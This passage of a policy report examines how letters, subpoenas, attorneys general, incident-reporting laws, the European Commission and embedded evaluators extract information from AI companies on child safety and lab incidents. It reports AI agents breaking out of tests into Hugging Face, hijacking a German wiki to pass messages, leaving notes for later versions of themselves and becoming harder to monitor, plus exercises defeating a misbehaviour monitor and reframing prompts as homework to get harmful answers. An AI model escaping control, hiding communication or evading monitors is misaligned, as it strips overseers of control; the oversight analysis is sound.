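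The earliest letter in the table is the easiest to judge. Padilla and Welch asked Character.AI, Chai and Luka, the maker of Replika, how well their safety measures worked, what data they had used to train their models and how they treated their safety staff. *Welch, Padilla Probe AI Chatbot Apps on Safeguards for Children* (Office of Senator Welch, 2025) acknowledges that Character.AI and Chai had already added safety features, though it was unclear how reliable these were. Character.AI told CNN that it was in contact with the senators' offices, while Luka and Chai did not respond to CNN, according to Futurism. The letter led to some contact with one company, but Character.AI's first two rounds of changes had followed lawsuits, and its next major restriction came almost seven months after the letter.

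### Meta's deleted rules

A journalist got Meta to change its chatbot rules before any legislator is known to have written about them. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters had obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that defined which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them.

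Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after receiving Reuters' questions. It called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. The *Wall Street Journal* had already reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with teenagers. Horwitz's evidence was harder to dismiss as a malfunction because Meta's staff had written that such behaviour was acceptable.

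The deletion is good evidence that a specific question can change a company's policy within days. It is weaker evidence that the product changed, since Meta admitted that it enforced its rules inconsistently. The company also declined to give Reuters the updated document. In a letter to Meta on 19 August, senators wrote that it was unclear what Meta had changed and whether the changes covered violent or false content for children (Office of Senator Schatz (2025)).

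Inquiries more plausibly influenced some of Meta's later changes. Meta announced new training for its chatbots on 29 August, two weeks after Hawley's first letter and four days after the attorneys general's warning. The company gave a more general reason, that it was still learning how young people used the tools. It announced parental controls on 17 October, the deadline Hawley had set for his second request, though this could be a coincidence. The pause in January 2026 came shortly before a trial in New Mexico, whose attorney general had accused Meta of failing to protect children. The trial explains the pause at least as well as a senator's request made four months earlier.

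### OpenAI's parental controls

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had confided in ChatGPT before he killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, and the *New York Times* published an article on the case the same day. Within hours, OpenAI published a post that referred to recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises and promised parental controls. On 2 September it said the controls would arrive within a month and that work on them was already under way.

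OpenAI made this promise before it received the FTC's order or Hawley's document request, so neither can have prompted the promise. The attorneys general had sent their warning a day before the lawsuit, but the content and timing of OpenAI's post point much more directly to the Raine case. If OpenAI was right that the work had already begun, even the lawsuit may only have led it to announce the work sooner.

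On the morning of 16 September, hours before Raine's father testified at the Senate hearing, OpenAI announced that it would try to estimate users' ages and treat suspected minors differently. The hearing probably affected the date of the announcement. It is harder to say whether it affected the plan itself, which must have taken longer to prepare.

OpenAI launched the parental controls on 29 September, as promised. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, restrict some features and receive an alert if the system detected signs of serious distress. Experts told Consumer Reports that teenagers could easily avoid the controls by opening a second account or using ChatGPT without logging in. One of them, Stephen Balkam of the Family Online Safety Institute, described the controls as "a kind of retrofitting" under public pressure.

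### Character.AI's ban

Character.AI went further than the other two companies. It limited teenagers to two hours a day of open-ended chat and said it would end such chats for them entirely by 25 November 2025. It cited news reports and questions from regulators about how these chats might affect teenagers even when filters worked perfectly. This is the clearest case of a company publicly naming an official inquiry as a reason for a major change.

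Character.AI did not name the lawsuits as a reason, but they may still have been one, since a company defending itself against wrongful-death claims would be unwise to describe a safety measure as a response to them. Still, lawsuits alone do not explain the timing well. Garcia had sued a year earlier, and Character.AI had responded then with much milder measures. By late October 2025 it had also received the FTC's order and Hawley's document request, and California had passed a law. But the legal pressure had grown too, because more families had sued in September.

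The senators announced the GUARD Act only a day before the ban, so Character.AI must have begun planning the change earlier, though its executives could easily have expected such a bill after the September hearing. The ban would also have been a fairly small sacrifice to pre-empt a law, because fewer than 10 per cent of the company's users said they were under 18. Lawmakers still wanted a law after the ban. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a bipartisan bill to keep minors off companion chatbots, although members acknowledged that final passage would be difficult, according to MLex (2026).

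The ban went beyond what California required. The state's SB 243 requires companies to tell users they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise be misled, and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind the minor to take a break at least every three hours, and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. The governor signed SB 243 and, on the same day, vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots from children altogether.

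SB 243 is a new law, but the federal inquiries did not prompt it. Steve Padilla, a California state senator, introduced the bill in January 2025, before U.S. Senator Alex Padilla wrote to any chatbot company. Its most important provision may be the right of injured users to sue. Jordan Mills (2026) points out in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that this lets them go to court without waiting for a regulator.

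A voluntary ban also depends on who owns the product. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a plan to sell or license substantially all of the company's assets in bankruptcy. According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, the lead bidder for the app had offered $10 million for a package that included users' accounts and chats. The offer was conditional on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users to consent again. A new owner would have to obey SB 243 in California but could reconsider the old management's voluntary measures.

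### What Hawley and the FTC obtained

Hawley's first request to Meta, like Grassley's to OpenAI in 2024, was hard to meet with general assurances. As chair of a Judiciary subcommittee, he asked for five groups of documents by 19 September 2025:

- every draft and version of the chatbot rules;
- the products they covered and how Meta enforced them;
- safety reviews and incident reports involving minors;
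- drafts of what Meta had told the public, regulators and Congress;
- records showing who had changed the rules, when and why.

Senator Hawley ordered Meta to preserve its records (Hawley, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025). Zuckerberg declined an invitation to testify, and after the hearing Hawley widened the inquiry to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025).

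Senator Hawley probably obtained some documents from Meta, but the evidence is thin. BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*, a post on a company's blog, reports that Meta handed over some material on risk assessments, safety reviews and its dealings with regulators. It also reports that Meta missed the deadline for full compliance, that senators called its responses incomplete and that Hawley raised the possibility of subpoenas. A statement from Hawley or Meta listing what Meta provided would be much better evidence.

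Meta's handling of other requests makes it plausible that it did not fully comply with the chatbot request. In March 2026 Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) complained that the company had not fully answered five letters from the previous year, on subjects including whistleblowers, advertising to teenagers and virtual reality. All three senators chaired the Judiciary Committee or one of its subcommittees. They did not list the chatbot request among the five, possibly because Meta had satisfied Hawley or because he was pursuing it separately. A whistleblower had given the senators a list of internal document titles, so they could now request specific documents by name.

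Hawley had wanted to know who approved Meta's chatbot policies, and the public learned more about those decisions from a state lawsuit. In January 2026 a New Mexico court made internal Meta documents public. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reported that, according to the state, the documents showed Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. Employees also wrote in March 2024 messages that he had rejected parental controls, according to Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*. Meta replied that the state had selected the documents and that they showed Zuckerberg directing staff to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users.

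The FTC can legally compel companies to answer questions. Its commissioners voted 3–0 to order Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain, among other things, how they enforced age restrictions and used personal information from conversations (FTC). Commissioner Mark Meador cited Horwitz's article in his statement, so the same alarm had reached both Congress and the regulator.

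The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave the companies 45 days to respond. In June 2026 the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex that the companies were cooperating and already sending data, but that he did not expect to publish a report until "sometime next year". That would be quick, since such studies usually take about five years. The main product changes of 2025 therefore came long before the commission had published any findings. If the orders influenced those changes, they did so because the companies knew a regulator would read their answers.

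Ferguson wanted to understand the market before bringing cases, and he planned to rely on existing law against deception and unfairness. A company could reasonably have worried more about the states. Ferguson praised Florida's attorney general for suing OpenAI that month.

### Do the protections work?

Independent tests suggest that ChatGPT's protections for teenagers improved at first but remained unreliable. Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, tested ChatGPT in October 2025, soon after the parental controls appeared. It found better guardrails but still rated the product "High Risk" and advised teenagers not to use it for mental health support.

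A year later the group's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had promoted as having stronger built-in protections. The researchers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the chatbot still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but that other protections failed and some got worse. Testers using more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating without triggering an alert. The institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s and asked OpenAI to stop marketing it.

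Common Sense Media had advised OpenAI on the original parental controls, and in January 2026 the two jointly backed a California measure on child safety and AI. By Lupia and McCubbins's reasoning, this partnership makes its criticism of OpenAI more believable.

The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group, ran a smaller test in October 2026. It opened four accounts registered to 13-year-olds in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada, and linked each to a parent's account. Researchers used each account to ask the same 30 questions about eating disorders, drugs, and suicide and self-harm. They judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, or 41 per cent. They then spent up to 20 more minutes trying to turn each of the 71 safe answers into a harmful one, often by describing the question as homework or fiction. This worked in 49 cases, raising the total to 98, or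 82 per cent.

These figures come from deliberately difficult questions and persistent users, so they don't show how often an ordinary teenager gets a dangerous answer. They also don't show what the answers would have been without the new protections. The center has an interest in the result because its research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings but objected that the researchers did not apply the method consistently across AI products.

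According to the center, ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases (Newsroom America, *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds*, 2026). Brinsa's breakdown by family is less stark. The British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions on suicide and self-harm, while the American and Canadian parents received nothing for at least five days after testing ended. Both accounts can be accurate because there were only three alerts across 120 tests, though a parent might need only one.

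It is unclear why two of the accounts produced no alert. Human reviewers at OpenAI decide whether to contact a parent, and outsiders cannot see which conversations reach them. Four accounts are also too few to show whether a user's country matters. The institute had found that alerts came only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive history, but the center's British and Irish accounts were new. OpenAI could answer the question by publishing how many conversations its system flags, how many its staff review and how many lead to an alert.

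Character.AI's ban depends on whether the company can recognise a child who claims to be an adult. If it can't, the ban will mainly stop teenagers who give their real age. The companies changed their conduct by deleting a rule, launching controls and withdrawing a feature, but it is far less certain that these three changes made children much safer.

### More letters in 2026

On 4 June 2026, Valerie Foushee, Mike Thompson and 33 other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Google DeepMind about shootings and suicides linked to their chatbots. Much of the letter concerns violence, including the killing of eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's automated system had flagged the attacker's conversations, but the company had not passed them to the police.

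In the letter, the members wrote that the two companies had "yet to respond with the urgency required to protect human safety" (Office of Representative Foushee (2026)). They were criticising how the companies had handled the danger, not their answers to earlier letters. The members asked for a staff briefing and for written answers to four questions by 18 June. The questions covered past investigations and penalties, data collected from minors, safety tests before release, and the companies' rules for alerting police or mental health organisations.

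It is unclear whether either company replied. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens ten weeks after the letter, but Florida had also sued OpenAI in June, so the timing is weak evidence that the letter led to the product. The members asked only for the companies' rules on contacting the police, not how often staff had considered contacting them or had decided against it.

Other senators, including Katie Britt and Brian Schatz, had asked for broader commitments in a letter to eight AI companies after reports of chatbots encouraging suicidal thoughts and self-harm among children. They wanted timely safety disclosures when companies released models, and long-term research into chatbots' psychological effects (Capitol Releases' *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies*). When a journalist asked about the letter, Anthropic and Meta pointed to their transparency websites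 and Microsoft declined to comment. Character.AI said it was reviewing the letter and welcomed working with legislators.

### Why companies may move faster for children

Companies changed more in these cases than after most letters about laboratory safety, probably in part because these cases had identifiable victims. Garcia and Raine's father could each tell senators what a chatbot had written to their child. No family could give similar testimony about the Hugging Face break-in or a safety test that OpenAI had rushed. Executives also find it harder to dismiss a named child's death as speculation.

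The evidence is also easier to get. The center found failures in ChatGPT with four free accounts and 30 questions, but legislators could not check OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face incident without the company's own logs.

Lawsuits make the threat more credible. By June 2026 families had brought at least 20 wrongful-death cases against AI companies, MLex reports. Courts can award damages in these cases and force companies to hand over documents, without any help from Congress. Hawley said at the hearing that companies would not change until they faced a jury (Office of Senator Hawley's *Chairman Hawley Exposes AI Chatbots for Harming Children*). If he was right, the main value of his hearing may have been to build support for letting more parents sue.

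Agreement between the parties helps, as Feinstein's theory predicts. A company can expect to outlast a minority party's letter, but it has less reason to feel safe when a Republican chair leads the inquiry and a committee approves a bill unanimously. By June 2026, at least seven states had also passed specific restrictions on how chatbots interact with minors. OpenAI's support in January for the California measure, which included independent audits and alerts to parents (Common Sense Media), suggests that the company expected some regulation and wanted to shape it.

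The same political pressure may lead companies and legislators to choose the wrong remedy. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that many of the nearly 100 state bills copy ineffective ideas from social media, such as age verification and blanket bans, and could cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected similarly to the GUARD Act, calling for "balance, not bans" (*Senators move to keep Big Tech's creepy companion bots away from kids*). The failed alerts are also a problem for Ambrose's approach, because parental controls protect a child only if they notify the parent when something is wrong.

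The companies also gave up relatively little to make these changes, and none had to delay its most advanced model. Meta could delete a few passages, OpenAI could add a settings page, and Character.AI lost a small share of its declared users.

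## Do subpoenas, regulators and outside evaluators obtain more than letters do?

Subpoenas, regulators and outside evaluators generally obtain more than letters do, but much of what they obtain never becomes public. A House committee used a subpoena to get internal emails from Meta that its earlier letter had not produced. The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, and can fine them for an incomplete answer. It has not published their replies. Outside evaluators working inside the two companies see evidence that no legislator is known to have seen, but the companies can cut confidential material from what the evaluators publish.

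### Subpoenas over alleged censorship

The fullest recent test of subpoenas on large technology companies concerned social media posts, not AI safety. In December 2022 Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman, wrote to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft asking for their communications with federal officials. He suspected that the Biden administration had pushed them to remove lawful posts. In February 2023, after becoming chair of the House Judiciary Committee, he subpoenaed their chief executives for similar material.

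Meta said it had delivered more than 53,000 pages by July and had begun sharing documents before the subpoena arrived. Jordan complained that few of them were internal messages. He scheduled a committee vote for 27 July on holding Mark Zuckerberg in contempt, then postponed it that day after Meta produced more internal documents. The timing suggests that the threatened vote prompted Meta to produce them, as a similar threat appears to have done with the White House travel office papers in the 1990s.

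Some of this was new information. In a July 2021 email, a Meta executive wrote that the company had removed claims that Covid-19 was man-made because of pressure from the administration and others, and that this had been a mistake. The committee published such messages in extracts and in a long staff report in May 2024. Its Republican majority chose the extracts, so readers saw only what one side of a political dispute had selected. The emails also did not settle what the pressure had achieved. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a related case, the Supreme Court noted that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and often used their own judgement.

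Meta's conduct changed as well. In August 2024 Zuckerberg wrote to Jordan that he regretted not being more outspoken about the pressure. He added that Meta no longer reduced the spread of posts in the United States while waiting for fact-checkers to review them. In January 2025 the company ended its American fact-checking programme. The subpoena is a weak explanation for that larger change, which came almost two years after it and two months after Donald Trump won the presidency. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison, and Zuckerberg described the election as a cultural turning point.

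The committee has a better claim to a change at Google, because Alphabet committed to the change in its answer to the committee. Jordan subpoenaed Alphabet again in March 2025. In September, the company's lawyers wrote to him that Biden officials had pressed it to remove Covid-19 videos that broke none of its rules. They also promised that YouTube would offer a way back to creators it had banned under Covid-19 and election rules it no longer applied. In October, YouTube began letting some banned creators apply for new channels. Alphabet was under other pressures too. YouTube had already dropped those rules, and within a week of the letter it agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump.

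The companies had less reason to resist these subpoenas than an AI developer might have. The documents showed them in a partly flattering light, as companies under government pressure, and moderating fewer posts saves money. An AI developer that handed over records of its past containment failures would be supplying evidence of its own mistakes that plaintiffs and state prosecutors could use.

Jordan extended the inquiry to AI in March 2025 with letters to 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. He asked whether the Biden administration had pressed them to make their models restrict lawful speech. There appears to be no public account of what the AI developers handed over in response, and no public congressional subpoena about the safety of AI models. The case for using such a subpoena therefore rests on how social media companies behaved.

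### What state attorneys general can demand

An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can sue a company for breaking state law. On 3 August 2026, 15 attorneys general, all Republicans, wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in. In their letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published, they asked the company to preserve eleven categories of material but did not ask it to answer any questions. The categories included records of any earlier intrusion by OpenAI's models, notes that one agent had apparently left for later versions of itself, and any concerns or recommendations about safeguards in testing.

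An American company must generally keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and this letter would make it hard for OpenAI to claim that it had not expected one. The attorneys general warned of sanctions for "spoliation", the loss or destruction of evidence. A court can fine a company for this or, in serious cases, tell a jury to assume that the missing material was unfavourable to the company. OpenAI could legally decline to tell Representative Greg Casar how many earlier incidents there had been, but deleting the records needed to count them would be much riskier.

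Attorneys general can also demand documents before they sue. Most states' consumer-protection laws let them issue a civil investigative demand, a court-enforceable order to hand over documents or answer questions. They don't need a committee's vote to issue one and, unlike Congress, can use the results to bring a case. The August letter included no such demand, and no later demand to OpenAI over the break-in appears to be public, though states often keep their investigations confidential.

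The letter also asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it could run them safely. OpenAI had halted the test behind the break-in two weeks before the letter, so the letter did not cause that. The letter's main value may come later, if a state sues. New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta made internal documents about chatbots public, but only more than two years after the state filed it in December 2023.

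### Duties to report incidents

Letters, subpoenas and lawsuits usually come after someone else has raised an alarm, whereas a reporting duty requires the company itself to raise it. The table compares three such duties, and its New York entry draws partly on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
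| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | The state's emergency services office; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | An office in the state's financial regulator |
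| EU AI Act, enforceable against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The EU's AI Office |

Like SB 53, the New York law requires large developers to publish their safety plans. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

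A company with a turnover of $50 billion could face an EU fine of up to $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. A developer of that size could easily treat the Californian fine as a cost of doing business, though it might still worry about the publicity.

These duties depend on what counts as an incident. SB 53 covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of the OpenAI agents' behaviour might qualify, but the company makes the first judgement. The cases that most interested legislators in 2026 were warnings of more serious harm, which the law may not require companies to report.

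The EU's definition causes similar problems. A serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. As Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, the voluntary code tells companies to consider "near misses" when they reassess risks. But it asks them to report only serious incidents, so a regulator may never hear about a near miss.

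### What OpenAI reported to Brussels

The EU duty has produced at least one report about the events that concerned Congress. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. This was a change from the previous autumn, when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information about any framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents. The Commission had published a form for such reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025).

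Outsiders cannot be sure how many incident reports OpenAI has filed. On 7 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier discussed the German website that OpenAI's agents had taken over and used to exchange messages. He said the Commission had received an incident report from the company, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* took this to mean a report about the website. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported that incident.

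Regnier may have been referring to the Hugging Face report, or OpenAI may have filed something the Commission did not count as a formal report. A public list of report titles and dates would show which, without revealing anything dangerous. The dates matter because the agents had used the website in the spring, and the Commission would not say when the report arrived.

A third incident shows that companies' reports cannot replace outside alarms. In September, independent security researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online library of software, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the allegation and that its agents had used the library for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident but had received no formal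 report. OpenAI may have had nothing to report if its description is right, but the AI Office could not have judged this without the researchers' disclosure.

That same month, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster and disclosed further cases of its models taking unexpected actions. The EU duty may have encouraged this, since the Commission had just warned companies to take incident reports seriously. The announcement could also have been a response to the researchers' findings, published a few days earlier, or to an agreement the previous weekend among the leaders of several AI companies to strengthen their safety work.

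American legislators may learn little from the Californian reports. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, and the state's emergency services office is to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in January 2027. These would not tell a senator whether a particular company had reported anything. Some secrecy is justified, because a report may describe a security flaw that others could exploit.

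### The Commission's questions

The Commission can also demand information that companies have not volunteered. It first used this power in late August 2026, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protected those models from theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of released models.

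Companies have to answer the Commission's formal requests. If a company ignores one, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine. The Act also allows fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information, so a company that gave the Commission partial answers like those Casar received from OpenAI would risk a fine. Congress can punish a false answer in some circumstances, but it has no comparable penalty for an incomplete answer to a letter.

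OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). A legislator who finds a voluntary reply inadequate can write again, as Casar did, but usually cannot compel a better one.

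The Commission later asked the two companies for more detail on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models were harder to monitor. Casar had asked both companies for a similar count of incidents in August and complained in September that neither had given one.

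OpenAI and Anthropic replied, and the Commission said in early December that it was "currently assessing" their answers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the Commission was also preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The replies may contain the total that American legislators never got, but the Commission has not published them. In September, The Next Web noted that the AI Office published nothing about how it used its powers.

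A formal investigation would face a dispute over whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, and both companies' models broke out during tests. OpenAI has also said that the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in was never on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over the incidents. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the break-ins could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the duties the EU imposes would be weakest for unreleased models, which outsiders know least about.

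The Commission has stronger sanctions than fines. In September Regnier told the companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). That threat may not be fully credible, because withdrawing a popular model would also hurt the European businesses that depend on it. No such order appears to be public.

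A company compelled to answer still writes the answer itself. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised in November, three policy organisations pointed out that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to develop the ability to check claims about test results and computing power use. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell supported the letter.

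### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators can already make such checks, because companies have invited them in. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since it launched GPT-4. In these tests, an outside team typically gets a model and examines what it can do. An embedded assessor has continuing, employee-like access to the company's systems and staff, and so also sees how the company uses and monitors its models.

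Anthropic and OpenAI announced such arrangements within about a month of each other in autumn 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six people from METR employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI therefore has assessors from more organisations than Anthropic does, and they could notice one another's mistakes, but each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Its right to redact seems broader than Anthropic's, because a company can regard almost any internal fact as confidential. How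 much the assessors can publish will depend on how the two companies use these rights.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their daily access, but bank examiners have legal authority to be there and report to a regulator that can punish the bank. METR works at Anthropic by agreement and cannot penalize it.

METR's earlier work shows that an invited evaluator can still be critical. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of using AI to automate research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey that METR considered too small and too crude in its questions to provide much evidence about the overall level of risk.

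METR could judge the report partly because it had seen more than the public had. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic gave it five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Casar judged that Anthropic had not fully answered most of his questions that summer. METR was easier to answer because it was asking about a single report and could keep what it learned confidential. Still, its experience suggests that some companies will tell a trusted evaluator things they would not put in a public letter.

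Evaluators can also test what a company says. METR's publications list includes a three-week exercise, published in October 2026, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee tried to defeat OpenAI's internal system for detecting misbehaving models. They found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. A legislator who asked whether such a system worked would have to rely on the company's own assessment.

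### What redaction removes

METR's November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, shows both the value and the limits of access. METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

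Legislators struggle to get figures like this, which describe a company's internal progress, give a period for comparison, and come from someone other than the company. This one also matters for safety, because faster progress leaves less time to test each model and write rules for it.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, since details of how AI accelerates research would be valuable to a competitor. But without that evidence, a senator or any other reader has little means of checking METR's estimate that progress had doubled in speed.

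METR has tried to make redactions harder to abuse. When it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by a model, METR (2026) read the full text and assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons for them. This helps readers who trust METR judge whether the cuts were reasonable without seeing the missing passages. METR raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it still needs companies' cooperation to get access.

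The new terms give METR more freedom than it had in some of its earlier work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. Under Anthropic's October terms, the company has to require a specific cut to keep information out of a report, and it cannot block the report.

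It is less clear whether METR's findings changed Anthropic's conduct. On 10 November, five days after the assessment, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The timing suggests that METR may have influenced the decision. But Anthropic said it had based the decision on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Anthropic also had a legal reason to be careful, because investors can sue over misleading statements in such filings.

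These arrangements are still voluntary, but Illinois's audits will make part of this access mandatory. Someone will then have to decide who counts as independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on this question.

### What a letter can still do

The table compares the routes by what they can demand, what they have produced so far and who sees it.

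| Route | What it can demand | What it has produced | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator's letter | Nothing; the company may decline | Replies, a few new facts and lists of unanswered questions | Usually the public |
| Congressional subpoena | Documents and testimony | Internal emails from Meta; none known about AI model safety | The committee, then the public in extracts |
| State attorney general | Documents and answers, enforceable in court | A warning to OpenAI to keep evidence; internal Meta documents through a lawsuit | The state, and sometimes the public if it sues |
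| Federal Trade Commission order | Written answers | Data from chatbot companies, but no report yet | The commission |
| Reporting duty | Notice of incidents above a threshold | At least one OpenAI report to the EU | Mostly the regulator |
| European Commission request | Complete and accurate information | Replies from OpenAI and Anthropic | The Commission |
| Embedded assessor | Only what the company has agreed to | A measured speed-up at Anthropic and weaknesses in monitoring | The assessor, then the public after redaction |

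Letters have the least legal force of these tools, but legislators usually publish them, often with an account of the reply, so outsiders can see what a company was asked and what it left out. The Commission may know far more than Casar does about OpenAI's incidents, but a journalist can learn more from Casar's list of the questions OpenAI left unanswered than from anything the Commission has released.

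Legislators can also use letters to request material already produced through the other routes. A senator could ask OpenAI for a copy of its incident report on Hugging Face, with dangerous details removed, and for the dates of any others it has sent to the AI Office. The company could refuse, but it could hardly claim that the information was too difficult to compile.

Unanswered letters can strengthen the case for binding rules. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders to call for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits. ARI (2026) and its co-signatories argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose. They cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers'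 accounts rather than Casar's letters, but his list of unanswered questions is specific evidence for the same argument.

A letter can also prepare the way for a subpoena. Most of the legislators who questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were Democrats in the minority. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November, according to a *Financial Times* article summarised by Uuk. They will chair the committees from January 2027, and they already know which questions the companies did not answer.

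## Why are companies' answers often vague, and can questioning make them less open?

Companies often answer vaguely because plaintiffs, investors and rivals can use a specific answer against them, while legislators can rarely punish a vague one. Questioning can make companies less open if those that volunteer bad news face more questions than those that stay silent. The AI cases of 2026 show signs of this, but they involve too few companies to measure the effect. American financial regulators get more specific answers by asking repeatedly and publishing the exchange, but they have powers that legislators lack.

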